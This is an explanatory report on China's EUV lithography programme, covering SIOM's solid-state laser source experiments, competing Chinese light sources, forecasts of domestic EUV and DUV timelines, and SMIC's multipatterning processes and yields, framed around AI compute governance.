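# The Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, China's EUV programme and AI compute governance

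## What the Shanghai institute has shown, and why EUV matters for AI chips

The Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics (SIOM) is a laser research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In March 2025 a group there published an experiment on a light source for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique that chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and export restrictions have kept them out of China since 2019, so China has to build its own if it wants to use EUV.

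This matters for AI because training and running large models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips. A government can try to influence AI development by controlling access to those chips and the data centres that house them, which policy researchers call compute governance. It works best at a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain controlled by so few firms that governments can restrict access to it. EUV lithography is an extreme example because only one company sells the machines. A working Chinese machine would make access harder to restrict.

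SIOM works on one component of such a machine, the light source. *Research Progress and Development Trend of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Source* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists six main subsystems: the light source, the illumination optics, the projection optics, the stage that holds the mask, the paired stages that hold the wafers, and the alignment system. It describes the source as the hardest part to run stably. A national programme of institutes and companies works on all six and already has a prototype machine in Shenzhen. Most forecasts of Chinese EUV are about that programme and contain little about SIOM.

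### Why a shorter wavelength helps

Lithography prints circuit patterns on a silicon wafer with light. The machine illuminates a mask that carries the pattern, shrinks the image and projects it onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The chipmaker repeats this layer by layer until the transistors and their wiring are complete. A short formula gives the finest pattern that one exposure can print:

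smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in. The factor k1 accounts for the rest of the process. Lin and colleagues put its physical limit at 0.25, so 0.3 is demanding but realistic.

The older technology is deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. Its most advanced form, immersion DUV, uses 193 nm light and puts water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With k1 at 0.3, the smallest half-pitch is 0.3 × 193 / 1.35, or about 43 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and ASML's standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, so their smallest half-pitch is 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12 nm. EUV can print smaller features even though its aperture is about a quarter of immersion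 DUV's, because its wavelength is about fourteen times shorter.

A chipmaker without EUV can still get below 43 nm by multipatterning, which means building one fine layer from several coarser patterning steps. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, relies on DUV for its successive advanced processes, N+2, N+3 and N+4. Every extra step takes time and adds a chance of error, and errors lower the yield, the share of dies or packages that work. Lin and colleagues cite a comparison by Samsung in which a single EUV exposure beat multiple immersion exposures on image quality, design difficulty, yield and cost. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC both brought in EUV at the 7 nm node. (A node is a generation of chip process. The number is a label, and nothing on a "7 nm" chip has to measure 7 nm.)

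In an AI chip, finer patterns improve the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, by fitting more transistors onto it and usually cutting the energy each operation takes. Most leading AI chips also carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the logic die and has its own supply chain. To compare totals across different chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

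### How the light source works

ASML makes its EUV light with a laser-produced plasma, in which a laser heats tin until the tin emits at 13.5 nm. Developers first tried other materials, which convert less of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. Lin and colleagues give this conversion efficiency as 1 to 2% for lithium and 0.6% for xenon. Tin reaches about 6%.

A generator sends a stream of molten tin droplets, each a few tens of micrometres across, through a vacuum chamber. A weak laser pulse, the pre-pulse, spreads each droplet into a better target for the main pulse. The main pulse heats the tin to hundreds of thousands of degrees and turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. The plasma radiates in all directions. A curved collector mirror focuses part of the light through an opening into the scanner, the body of the machine, where more mirrors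 carry it to the mask and the wafer. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, ASML's current systems use 50,000 droplets a second and fire at each one twice.

EUV systems use mirrors instead of lenses because nearly every material absorbs EUV light. The mirrors are coated with alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, which reflect about 70% of the light at best. They do so only in a narrow band of wavelengths, so engineers count only the light in a 2% band around 13.5 nm as usable. The power that reaches the scanner is roughly the laser power times the conversion efficiency times the fraction of light that isn't lost on the way, minus a reserve for controlling the exposure dose.

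Lin and colleagues report that ASML used a 21.5 kW laser to deliver 250 W of EUV to the scanner. At a conversion efficiency of 5.5%, the low end of the range they give, that laser makes nearly 1,200 W of usable light at the plasma, so about four-fifths of the light was lost before it reached the scanner.

Source power determines how fast a machine can expose wafers. According to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), ASML's 250 W source supported volume production at 125 wafers an hour in 2018. The source in ASML's current machine, the NXE:3800E, delivers more than 500 W. In February, van Gerven's *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (2026) reported that ASML had validated a proof of concept at 1,000 W. heise online expects that version to be ready for mass production by 2030.

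### Carbon dioxide or solid state

ASML drives its source with a carbon dioxide (CO2) laser at a wavelength of 10.6 μm because this lets more of the EUV light escape the tin plasma. Laser light can penetrate a plasma only up to a critical density, which varies with 1/wavelength², so a 1 μm laser reaches plasma about 100 times as dense as a CO2 laser does. Dense tin plasma emits a lot of EUV light but also reabsorbs much of it. A CO2 laser deposits its energy in thinner plasma, close to where the EUV light emerges, so less of the light is reabsorbed. Lin and colleagues add that CO2 lasers produce less debris and a cleaner spectrum.

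CO2 lasers are also huge. The drive laser that the German firm TRUMPF builds for ASML weighs more than 17 tonnes, according to TMTPost's *厚度决定速度*, a Chinese article on EUV sources. The Japanese firm Gigaphoton once proposed a 52 kW CO2 system, and Lin and colleagues report that the upgrade would have needed another 15 square metres of factory floor and another 600 kW of electricity.

SIOM's alternative is a solid-state laser, which generates light in a crystal at a wavelength of about 1 μm. *Experimental Study on EUV Radiation Characteristics of 1 μm Laser‐Excited Solid Sn* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the 2025 headlines, lists its advantages as small size, high electrical efficiency and the potential for high power. China may have a further reason to use one, because TRUMPF supplies its drive laser only to ASML. A Chinese EUV source therefore needs a different laser, and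 copying the CO2 design is only one way to get it.

### The 2025 experiment

Lin Nan, the corresponding author of the SIOM paper, came to the institute from ASML. Lin's Beihang University staff page, *林楠Homepage*, lists Lin as a research scientist at ASML from October 2015 to April 2021, and also as head of light-source technology in ASML's research department. That work may not have been on the tin source used in the scanners, since the ASML patents under Lin's name in a patent database, *Nan LIN*, cover light sources for inspecting and measuring chips. Lin worked at SIOM from May 2021 to September 2025, as a researcher and deputy director of its key laboratory for ultra-intense lasers. zhangxinyue (2025), in *China Achieves Breakthrough in EUV Light Source Technology*, calls Lin the institute's chief technology officer, but the staff page doesn't list that title. Lin has been a professor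 at Beihang since October 2025, so descriptions of Lin as SIOM's current EUV lead are out of date.

Hu and colleagues used a modest set-up, firing nanosecond pulses from a 1 μm laser (neodymium in a garnet crystal, a standard laboratory type) at solid tin in a vacuum chamber. An energy meter, which they calibrated with help from a synchrotron laboratory, measured the light in the 2% band, and a spectrometer recorded everything from 7 to 23 nm. As they raised the laser's intensity from 10 billion to 82 billion watts per square centimetre, efficiency rose about fivefold to a peak of 3.42%. It fell at higher intensities.

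At the best setting, only 7.04% of the EUV light fell inside the usable band, and the spectrum dipped around 13.5 nm because the dense plasma absorbed its own light. Dividing the 3.42% conversion efficiency by that 7.04% share suggests that roughly half of the laser's energy came out as EUV light of some wavelength, nearly all of it useless for lithography. zhangxinyue mentions an earlier result from Lin's team with a "record-breaking" efficiency of 52.5%, but that figure is for broadband EUV light and doesn't measure how much a scanner could use.

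The usual benchmark for commercial sources is a conversion efficiency of about 5.5%. Before collection losses, a source supplying 600 W of EUV, slightly more than ASML's present class, would need 600 / 0.0342, or about 17.5 kW of laser power, at SIOM's efficiency and about 10.9 kW at 5.5%. If only a fifth of the light remains after those losses, as in the 250 W source, the requirements rise to roughly 83 kW and 52 kW. The 52 kW figure is believable, since heise online puts ASML's present drive lasers at up to 40 kW for a somewhat weaker source.

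The gap between 3.42% and 5.5% means that the solid-state route needs about 1.6 times the laser power for the same light. This does not rule out the idea. On electricity alone, the route breaks even if the solid-state laser is at least 1.6 times as efficient at turning mains power into laser light, which looks achievable. But somebody still has to build a pulsed solid-state laser of several tens of kilowatts, with well-shaped pulses, that a factory can run day and night.

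In *Light sources for EUV lithography*, Fomenkov et al. (2017), engineers at ASML, list what a powerful source needs: high laser power, high conversion efficiency, a collector that reflects well and lasts, and advanced controls. Hu and colleagues measured conversion efficiency but did not test sustained power, debris or the lifetime of any component.

The solid target is the main reason to be careful here. Tin slabs are convenient in a laboratory, but they produce a lot of debris, which coats the collector mirror. Lin and colleagues' own review describes how earlier developers began with solid tin, tried restructuring it to raise efficiency and reduce debris, and moved to droplets when this fell short of commercial needs. The tolerances are tight. ASML's collector loses less than 0.05% of its reflectivity per billion pulses, but at 50,000 pulses a second, that could still add up to about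 6% in a month of continuous running.

History also suggests that developers reach good efficiency figures long before they build good sources. Gigaphoton announced 5.2% in July 2012, the trade site optics.org reported in *Gigaphoton's extreme UV source hits 5.2% efficiency* (2012). That is well above SIOM's figure thirteen years later. Gigaphoton later reached 250 W, but according to TMTPost its sources have never been used in ASML's scanners and serve mainly for inspection and measurement. This evidence is imperfect, because ASML bought Gigaphoton's rival Cymer in 2013 and had little reason to buy sources from another company.

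The group has kept working on the density problem. In *Characteristics of extreme ultraviolet emissions from interaction between delay-adjustable dual-wavelength laser*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) still used a slab target but added a green pre-pulse 10 or 20 nanoseconds before the main pulse, so that the main pulse would meet thinner plasma. Efficiency rose by a relative 4% at one measuring angle and 18% at another, and the usable share of the spectrum rose to 12.2%. Lin's 2026 publications include work on 2 μm lasers, for which the critical density is a quarter of that at 1 μm. Lin, at least, may therefore not regard 1 μm as the obvious end point. zhangxinyue reports that the team hopes to approach 6% efficiency with a solid-state system, but nobody at SIOM has shown this.

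### Two other Chinese sources

A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology heats its plasma with an electric discharge. The industry also considered discharge sources before ASML settled on laser-produced plasma. The Harbin project won a first prize at a provincial innovation competition on 30 December 2024, according to a news report reposted by the forum user AernaLingus. The source's reported output is about 100 W, but the figure is unconfirmed and means little unless we know where the group measured it and for how long.

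The prototype that Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed at an industrial fair in October 2026 is better documented. According to the company's specification, its FlintNano source turns a 1,000 W laser into more than 15 W of EUV and runs for more than 100 hours without a break, though EconoTimes could not verify that this was the model on display. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* traces the company to a gas-discharge plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University. There is no evidence of a link to SIOM.

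Langdao does not state where it measured the 15 W, so it is unclear how much power would reach a scanner. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), a short Hungarian report, gives the conversion efficiency as above 2%. At 2%, a 1,000 W laser produces 20 W at the plasma. For 15 W to reach a scanner, three quarters of that light would have to survive the path from the plasma, where ASML's 250 W source lost four fifths. Unless the true efficiency is far higher than 2%, the company probably measured close to the plasma, and a scanner would receive nearer 3 W. If throughput scales with power from ASML's 125 wafers an hour at 250 W, 15 W would expose seven or eight wafers an hour, and 3 W fewer than two.

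A low-power source could still be used in inspection tools, which need far less light than scanners do, and Hu and colleagues name inspection as a use for their own work. TMTPost describes Langdao's prototype as the first Chinese system to get the laser, tin droplets, collector, vacuum and controls all working together, which SIOM's experiment did not attempt. For estimating when China will have an EUV machine, 100 hours from a complete source, if the specification holds up, is probably more informative than a higher efficiency on a tin slab. Langdao's staff at the fair said mass production of the light source alone was three to five years away.

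## When China could make chips with its own EUV machines

Since early 2025, China has had a machine that emits EUV light. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished the prototype and was testing it. The machine took up nearly a whole factory floor and had not made a working chip, according to a summary of the Reuters investigation in TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Reuters reported that the official target was working chips by 2028, but that people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

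The team relied heavily on foreign parts. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written in June 2026 by the AI Futures Project and another blog, The Substrate, reports that some came from older ASML machines, some from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets and intermediary companies that hid the buyer, and some from the Japanese DUV makers Canon and Nikon. About 100 recent graduates reverse-engineer components and earn bonuses when they reassemble one successfully. The Chinese government runs the project, apparently with a large role for Huawei, which also designs AI chips. It is unclear whether the prototype uses anything from SIOM, whose 3.42% result came from a laboratory bench.

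An exposed wafer would be the next sign of progress, because it would show that the source, mirrors, mask and stages had worked together at least once. There seems to be no public report of one. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described the machine as a prototype that had made no chips.

Even an exposed wafer would prove fairly little about production. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, gave the example of the South Korean firm Esol in an interview for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). Esol develops EUV sources for inspection systems and could truthfully announce that it had printed a pattern with one, but Ahn thinks that would have little significance for commercial chipmaking.

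### What each forecast is about

The published dates for Chinese EUV range from 2028 to 2044, but they refer to different events. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) blurs even the official target by describing 2028 as the start of mass production, which is far harder than making a working chip with a prototype.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is the best-known optimist. He predicted on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project objects that "pre-commercial" is vague, since the word could describe ASML's EUV machines at any time from 2006 to 2019.

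The investment bank UBS expects no viable Chinese alternative to ASML's EUV machines within a decade. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that the bank's analysts studied patents on light sources and laser subsystems and concluded that China is about where ASML was in 2004, fifteen years before ASML mass-produced EUV tools. Taken literally, that comparison implies Chinese mass production in about 2041. But patents on lasers and light sources reveal little about progress on mirrors or wafer stages, and a surge in filings may partly reflect increased funding.

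The head of the chip business at Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, also thinks 15 years is a reasonable assumption, according to the Chinese news page 凤凰网's *对华禁售EUV光刻机 美欧成最大输家* (2026). Few people know more about the mirrors, but Zeiss isn't a neutral observer, because ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them. The chip chief also conceded that outsiders can hardly judge how far Chinese teams have got.

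Older forecasts are harder to use. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, but didn't specify a machine or a node. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about a "fully functional" EUV machine, but a single prototype might meet that description years before any factory could use one.

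| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, via Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, via Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel | Pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 |
| UBS | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines | After about 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial production at 5 nm or better | 2037 to 2044 |
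| Head of Zeiss's chip business | A domestic EUV machine | About 2041 |

Most of these forecasts can be true together. ASML shipped EUV demonstration tools between 2006 and 2008 and had its first full prototype, the NXE:3100, in 2010, two to four years later. If the Shenzhen machine of 2025 is equivalent to a demonstration tool, China would have a full prototype between 2027 and 2029 at the same pace. The AI Futures Project's comparison therefore implies something like Patel's pre-commercial machine by 2030, and UBS's forecast is compatible with both.

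Volume production is the milestone that matters for AI compute, because a pre-commercial machine makes few wafers, and does so unreliably. The AI Futures Project thinks China might want more than 100 EUV machines a year if it tries to close the gap with the United States in AI chips.

### Where the late-2030s dates come from

The AI Futures Project forecasts when China will reach large-scale commercial use of EUV at 5 nm and immersion DUV at 7 nm. It measures how long ASML and its customers took to reach that stage and adds that time to a Chinese starting point. An industry-level calculation measures from the start of development, and a product-level calculation measures from the ASML machine that most resembles China's best current one.

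| Calculation | Time taken outside China | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, industry | 23 years (1997 to 2020) | 2015 or 2021 | 2038 or 2044 |
| EUV, product | 12 or 14 years (2008 or 2006 to 2020) | 2025 | 2037 or 2039 |
| DUV, industry | 30 years (1988 to 2018) | 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV, industry | 27 years (1991 to 2018) | 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, product | 8 or 11 years (2007 to 2015 or 2018) | 2025 | 2033 or 2036 |

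An American-led industry consortium began commercial EUV development in 1997, and TSMC used EUV for 5 nm production in 2020. China's start could be dated to 2015, when the "Made in China 2025" plan set EUV as a goal, or to 2021, when Huawei and others began working on it seriously. The product-level estimate is a range because the Shenzhen prototype could resemble either ASML's 2006 demonstration tools or its 2008 ones.

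For DUV, the industry calculation compares the first research tool in 1988 with the 2002 founding of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long China's main lithography company. It also compares ASML's first commercial DUV tool in 1991 with SMEE's first in 2011. Both comparisons run to 2018, when TSMC began 7 nm production. The product calculation compares a Chinese immersion prototype from 2025 with ASML's 2007 machines.

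The two EUV calculations agree fairly well, but their agreement provides less support than it seems to, because they share an end point and both rely on ASML's history. Canon and Nikon also tried to make EUV commercially viable and failed, so a forecast based only on ASML estimates how long China would take if it succeeds, not how likely it is to succeed. Matching the Chinese prototype to ASML's demonstration tools may also overstate China's progress, since ASML shipped those tools to customers, while the prototype depends on salvaged foreign parts and is not known to have made any chips.

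The dates could also be too late, and the DUV dates probably are. Between 1988 and 2018 the industry was working through successive nodes, and for most of that time nobody was trying to make 7 nm chips. ASML's 7 nm-capable machine, the NXT:1980Di, was on sale three years before TSMC started 7 nm production. China doesn't have to repeat that history, because it knows which machine it wants and SMIC already makes 7 nm chips on imported machines.

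This objection is weaker for EUV, because chipmakers were waiting for the machine. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep development going. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, the optics, the mask and the exposure environment each took around ten years to get close to production readiness. If Chinese teams had started on all four in 2021 and matched that pace, they would be close in about 2031, and the complete machine would then have to pass trials in a factory. This crude calculation suggests that volume production before about the early 2030s would require China to outpace ASML on every component.

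### Could China go faster than ASML?

To reach volume production by 2030, China would have to do in five years what took ASML 12 to 14. If it moved twice as fast as ASML did, it would reach volume production in 2031 or 2032.

China's programme does have advantages. Decades of published research have shown that xenon and many other approaches don't work, so a Chinese team can skip them. China has also hired people who know what the papers leave out. Sources in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. CSET's experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined.

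Espionage may fill some of the remaining gaps. Chinese hackers have breached ASML and related institutions several times, and the AI Futures Project expects that ASML would struggle to stop a determined state effort. Money constrains China less than it constrained ASML's suppliers, who needed a business case before they invested. China's main national chip fund has $48 billion to spend in its current phase and names lithography as an investment target.

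In June 2026 a rumour spread that a complete ASML EUV machine had reached China despite the export ban. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that the rumour was met with ridicule. If it were true, engineers in China could see how the whole system fits together, which they can't fully learn from salvaged parts. They would still have to reproduce a machine with more than 100,000 components, and ASML itself relies on 5,100 suppliers.

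The advantage from AI is the hardest to estimate. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help write. Better simulation could replace some physical experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. The AI Futures Project says this could make its dates earlier but doesn't estimate by how much. The change could be large, since the dates are based on how fast human engineers worked in the 2000s and 2010s. However, finding out why a machine fails still requires running wafers through it for months.

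China is weakest at that last stage. ASML could draw on Zeiss for optics and TRUMPF for lasers, both world leaders before EUV existed. Many Chinese suppliers grew out of universities and state institutes, and the AI Futures Project gives SIOM as one of its two examples. One missing material can hold up everything else. Chinese firms have barely started research on EUV photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Even for immersion DUV, they hold less than 1% of the resist market, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

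A toolmaker also needs chipmakers willing to lose time and wafers on an immature machine. ASML had TSMC, Samsung and Intel. SMIC is much smaller and less experienced, with revenue of $8 billion in 2024 against TSMC's $122 billion in 2025, and its engineers may find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a defect. Chinese chipmakers have also avoided domestic lithography when they could buy from ASML, and SMEE has sold hardly any of its 90 nm machines. Export controls are now weakening that preference, and the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would weaken it further by blocking more DUV imports.

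Stolen designs and experienced staff help more with getting a first machine to work than with the long factory trials that follow. China may therefore produce a working EUV chip sooner than ASML's history suggests but still need most of a decade to reach volume production.

### The first test: domestic immersion DUV

A partial test of these forecasts came within weeks. In late July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group.

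Aishengna was founded in August 2023, has two state-owned shareholders and has no website. It has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with ties to Huawei. SMIC had been testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine since 2025. Aishengna's planned customers are SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered the first five machines.

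The AI Futures Project's mid-2030s forecast was for large-scale commercial use of immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips. Some commentators took the news as a humiliation for the forecasters, and *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, pointed out that the forecast was barely a month old. The same June post had also noted that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production as early as 2027, and expected a machine comparable to one that ASML first shipped in 2009. Five machines in 2026 put China slightly ahead of that plan, but at a very small scale compared with ASML's output, which James gives as 130 machines a year.

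The step from 28 nm to 7 nm is large. An immersion machine can print 28 nm-class features in one exposure, but a 7 nm chip needs multipatterning, in which each pattern must line up almost perfectly with the one before. Engineers call this accuracy overlay, and errors that a 28 nm chip can tolerate will ruin a 7 nm one. ASML needed six years to get from its 2009 machine to the NXT:1980Di. JP Morgan analysts wrote in response to the July news that high-volume manufacturing depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. Reuters' source expected Aishengna's machine to need more testing.

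The machines are also not fully domestic, which was part of Patel's forecast. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) reports that some critical components come from Japan and that delays at Chinese suppliers have slowed production. In September, Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the flagship Chinese DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses, which Zeiss sells only to ASML. If Chinese firms can't make an equivalent lens, the plan for 20 machines in 2027 depends on how many Zeiss lenses they can obtain.

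In November, DIGITIMES reported that SMEE claims that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking lithography systems are domestic and that the systems are entering volume production (*China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). The share of domestic parts is a poor guide to progress, because the remaining parts may include the lens. Langdao also claims 90% for its EUV source (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026), but the source is far too weak for volume production. Ahn told Jo that China announced a DUV machine a few years ago, and that Ahn has yet to hear of it in mass production.

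UBS's forecast challenges the mid-2030s date more seriously than the July news does. The bank expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion DUV systems in two to five years, or 2028 to 2031, while the AI Futures Project's range starts in 2032. The two forecasts may again refer to different events, since press accounts of the UBS note don't specify 7 nm. Even so, a factory with dozens of domestic machines could gather the data to improve them much faster than one with a single prototype.

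Other evidence also leans towards the earlier end. A group of Chinese academics and industry executives has proposed that China should have a fully domestic 7 nm line in trial operation under the five-year plan that runs to 2030. That would put large-scale use in the early 2030s if all went well. Stanciuc reports that Huawei is funding lithography suppliers and pushing their tools into SMIC. This weakens the old objection that no Chinese factory would use them. The AI Futures Project said that the use of many Yuliangsheng machines at SMIC would be a far more important sign than an announcement. Domestic 7 nm DUV now looks more likely to arrive in the early 2030s than in the mid-2030s, provided that China solves the lens problem.

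An early success in DUV would justify only a modest change to the EUV dates. SMIC can compare a domestic DUV machine with ASML machines on the same factory floor and fit it into a 7 nm process that already works. It has no EUV machine to compare a domestic one with, and no working EUV process.

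## What SMIC and Huawei can make without EUV

SMIC has shipped 7 nm-class chips since about 2022, using multipatterning on immersion DUV machines such as ASML's NXT:1980. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues noted in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 SemiAnalysis report, that export rules still allowed those machines into China and even into some SMIC factories.

### How multipatterning works

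Engineers usually describe a dense row of lines by its full pitch, which is twice the half-pitch. The smallest pitch that one immersion exposure can print is about 80 nm in practice (a k1 of about 0.28) and about 71 nm at the physical limit. The finest wires on SMIC's newest process have a pitch of 32.5 nm.

The simplest way to go below the limit is to expose and etch twice. The chipmaker prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm and etches them into a hard layer on the wafer. It then coats the wafer again, exposes a second set of lines shifted by 40 nm, and etches those too. The combined pattern has a pitch of 40 nm. This only works if the second exposure lines up accurately with the first. If the lines are 20 nm wide, the gaps between them should be too, but a 3 nm alignment error makes the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nm.

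Self-aligned double patterning gets the same density from one exposure of the lines:

1. The chipmaker prints temporary ridges at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. It covers them with a thin, even film.
3. It etches straight down, which removes the film from the tops of the ridges and the floor between them but leaves it on the sides.
4. It dissolves the ridges, and each one leaves behind two thin walls.

The walls have a pitch of 40 nm and serve as the mask for the next etch. The film's thickness sets their position, so no second exposure has to line up with the first.

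Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats the double-patterning process, using the walls from the first round as the ridges for the second. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip and concluded that SMIC probably uses this method to make its transistor fins, the upright strips of silicon that carry the current. A printed pitch of 128 nm becomes 64 nm after the first round and 32 nm after the second. The finest wires also need quadruple patterning, because double patterning can't produce a pitch below about 36 nm, even at the physical limit.

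Each round adds at least one deposition, several etches and more cleaning and measurement. The method produces only long parallel lines, so the chipmaker needs further exposures to cut them into useful shapes, and those cuts have to line up. Small errors in the ridges or the film carry through to the finished pattern. In the chip that Ahmad and Wagner examined, the finest wires alternated between roughly 21.5 and 24 nm wide, and their trenches were narrower at the bottom than those in the double-patterned layers above.

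If a process had 30 extra steps and each ruined 1% of the dies, about a quarter of the dies would be lost. Extra steps also take up machine time, so a factory with a fixed set of tools makes fewer wafers a month.

### From N+2 to N+4

N+2 first appeared in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, the chip that brought Huawei back to making its own phone processors. The process is said to be a close copy of TSMC's 7 nm process, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. N+3 followed in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner found that its basic circuit cells are 9.5% shorter than N+2's and its transistor gates are spaced 9.5% closer together, which makes a cell about 18% smaller in area. SMIC also reduced the spacing of the finest wires by 19%, and this change took them from double to quadruple patterning.

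N+4 would need further changes of the same kind. Ahmad and Wagner describe a plausible version in which another important wiring layer moves to quadruple patterning. They think each change is feasible alone, but that combining them would be harder than moving from N+2 to N+3 and would probably take longer.

| Process | Use | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | Huawei phone chips from 2023 | About 93 (calculated from cell size) |
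| TSMC N6 | An improved 7 nm process | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | Kirin 9030, Ascend 950 | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 | Probably Ascend 970, in 2028 | About 138 (projected) |
| TSMC N3P | Nvidia's Rubin chips | 224 |

Analysts disagree about whether N+3 counts as a 5 nm process. TechInsights, a chip teardown firm, has described it in different ways. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (11 December 2025) called N+3 a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology, significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. A week later, its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* described N+3's performance as approaching 5 nm class. Epoch AI, which tracks AI computing power, calls N+3 a 7 nm node but also groups it with N+4 as "5–7 nm equivalent".

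Judged by density, N+3 is better described as a 7 nm process. It is only about 5% denser than TSMC's N6 and half as dense as N3P. Ahmad and Wagner's version of N+4 would be about as dense as TSMC's 5 nm process, which entered production in 2020. If N+4 arrives with the Ascend 970 in late 2028, SMIC will be about eight years behind TSMC on density.

Density also makes SMIC's process look somewhat better than it is. Ahmad and Wagner report that one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 W, compared with 4.5 W for the Kirin core. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's process. But an operator running thousands of AI chips has to pay for the extra electricity and cooling whatever the cause.

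### Yield and the size of the die

There seems to be no public measurement of N+3's yield. The percentages that have circulated for SMIC's older processes are rumours and reveal little about N+3. In a comment carried by 3DTested, TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy said he expects significant yield problems. Patel and colleagues called yields on SMIC's 7 nm-class processes poor and gave the size of the Ascend dies as one reason.

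Large dies are harder to make because each one covers more of the wafer and is more likely to include a defect. If defects fall at random, a simple formula gives the share of dies without any:

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of the Kirin 9020, a phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of these dies work, there are about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The 70% is an assumption, and the Kirin 9020 was made on N+2, so even its actual yield might not apply to the newer process. The table therefore repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher starting yield.

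| Assumed yield at 137 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Yield at 665 mm² | Yield at 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| 85% | 62% | 45% | 39% |

This probably explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks the reason is yield, since many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC and the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

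A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 complete dies of 665 mm² or 143 of 400 mm². In the 70% case, about 14 of the large dies work, enough for seven 910Cs, or 50 of the small ones, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Some of the gain comes from using less silicon per chip, but the usable share of the wafer also doubles. Huawei gains more from small dies when SMIC's process is worse.

The formula probably underestimates the yield of finished products. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies free of defects, and a designer can include spare cores or switch off faulty ones and still sell the chip. Packaging losses, however, reduce the yield.

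### Where Ascend dies come from

TSMC made Huawei's advanced chips until US export controls ended the arrangement in late 2020. Huawei later got around the controls by ordering through another company, Sophgo. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei obtained roughly $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers this way in 2024.

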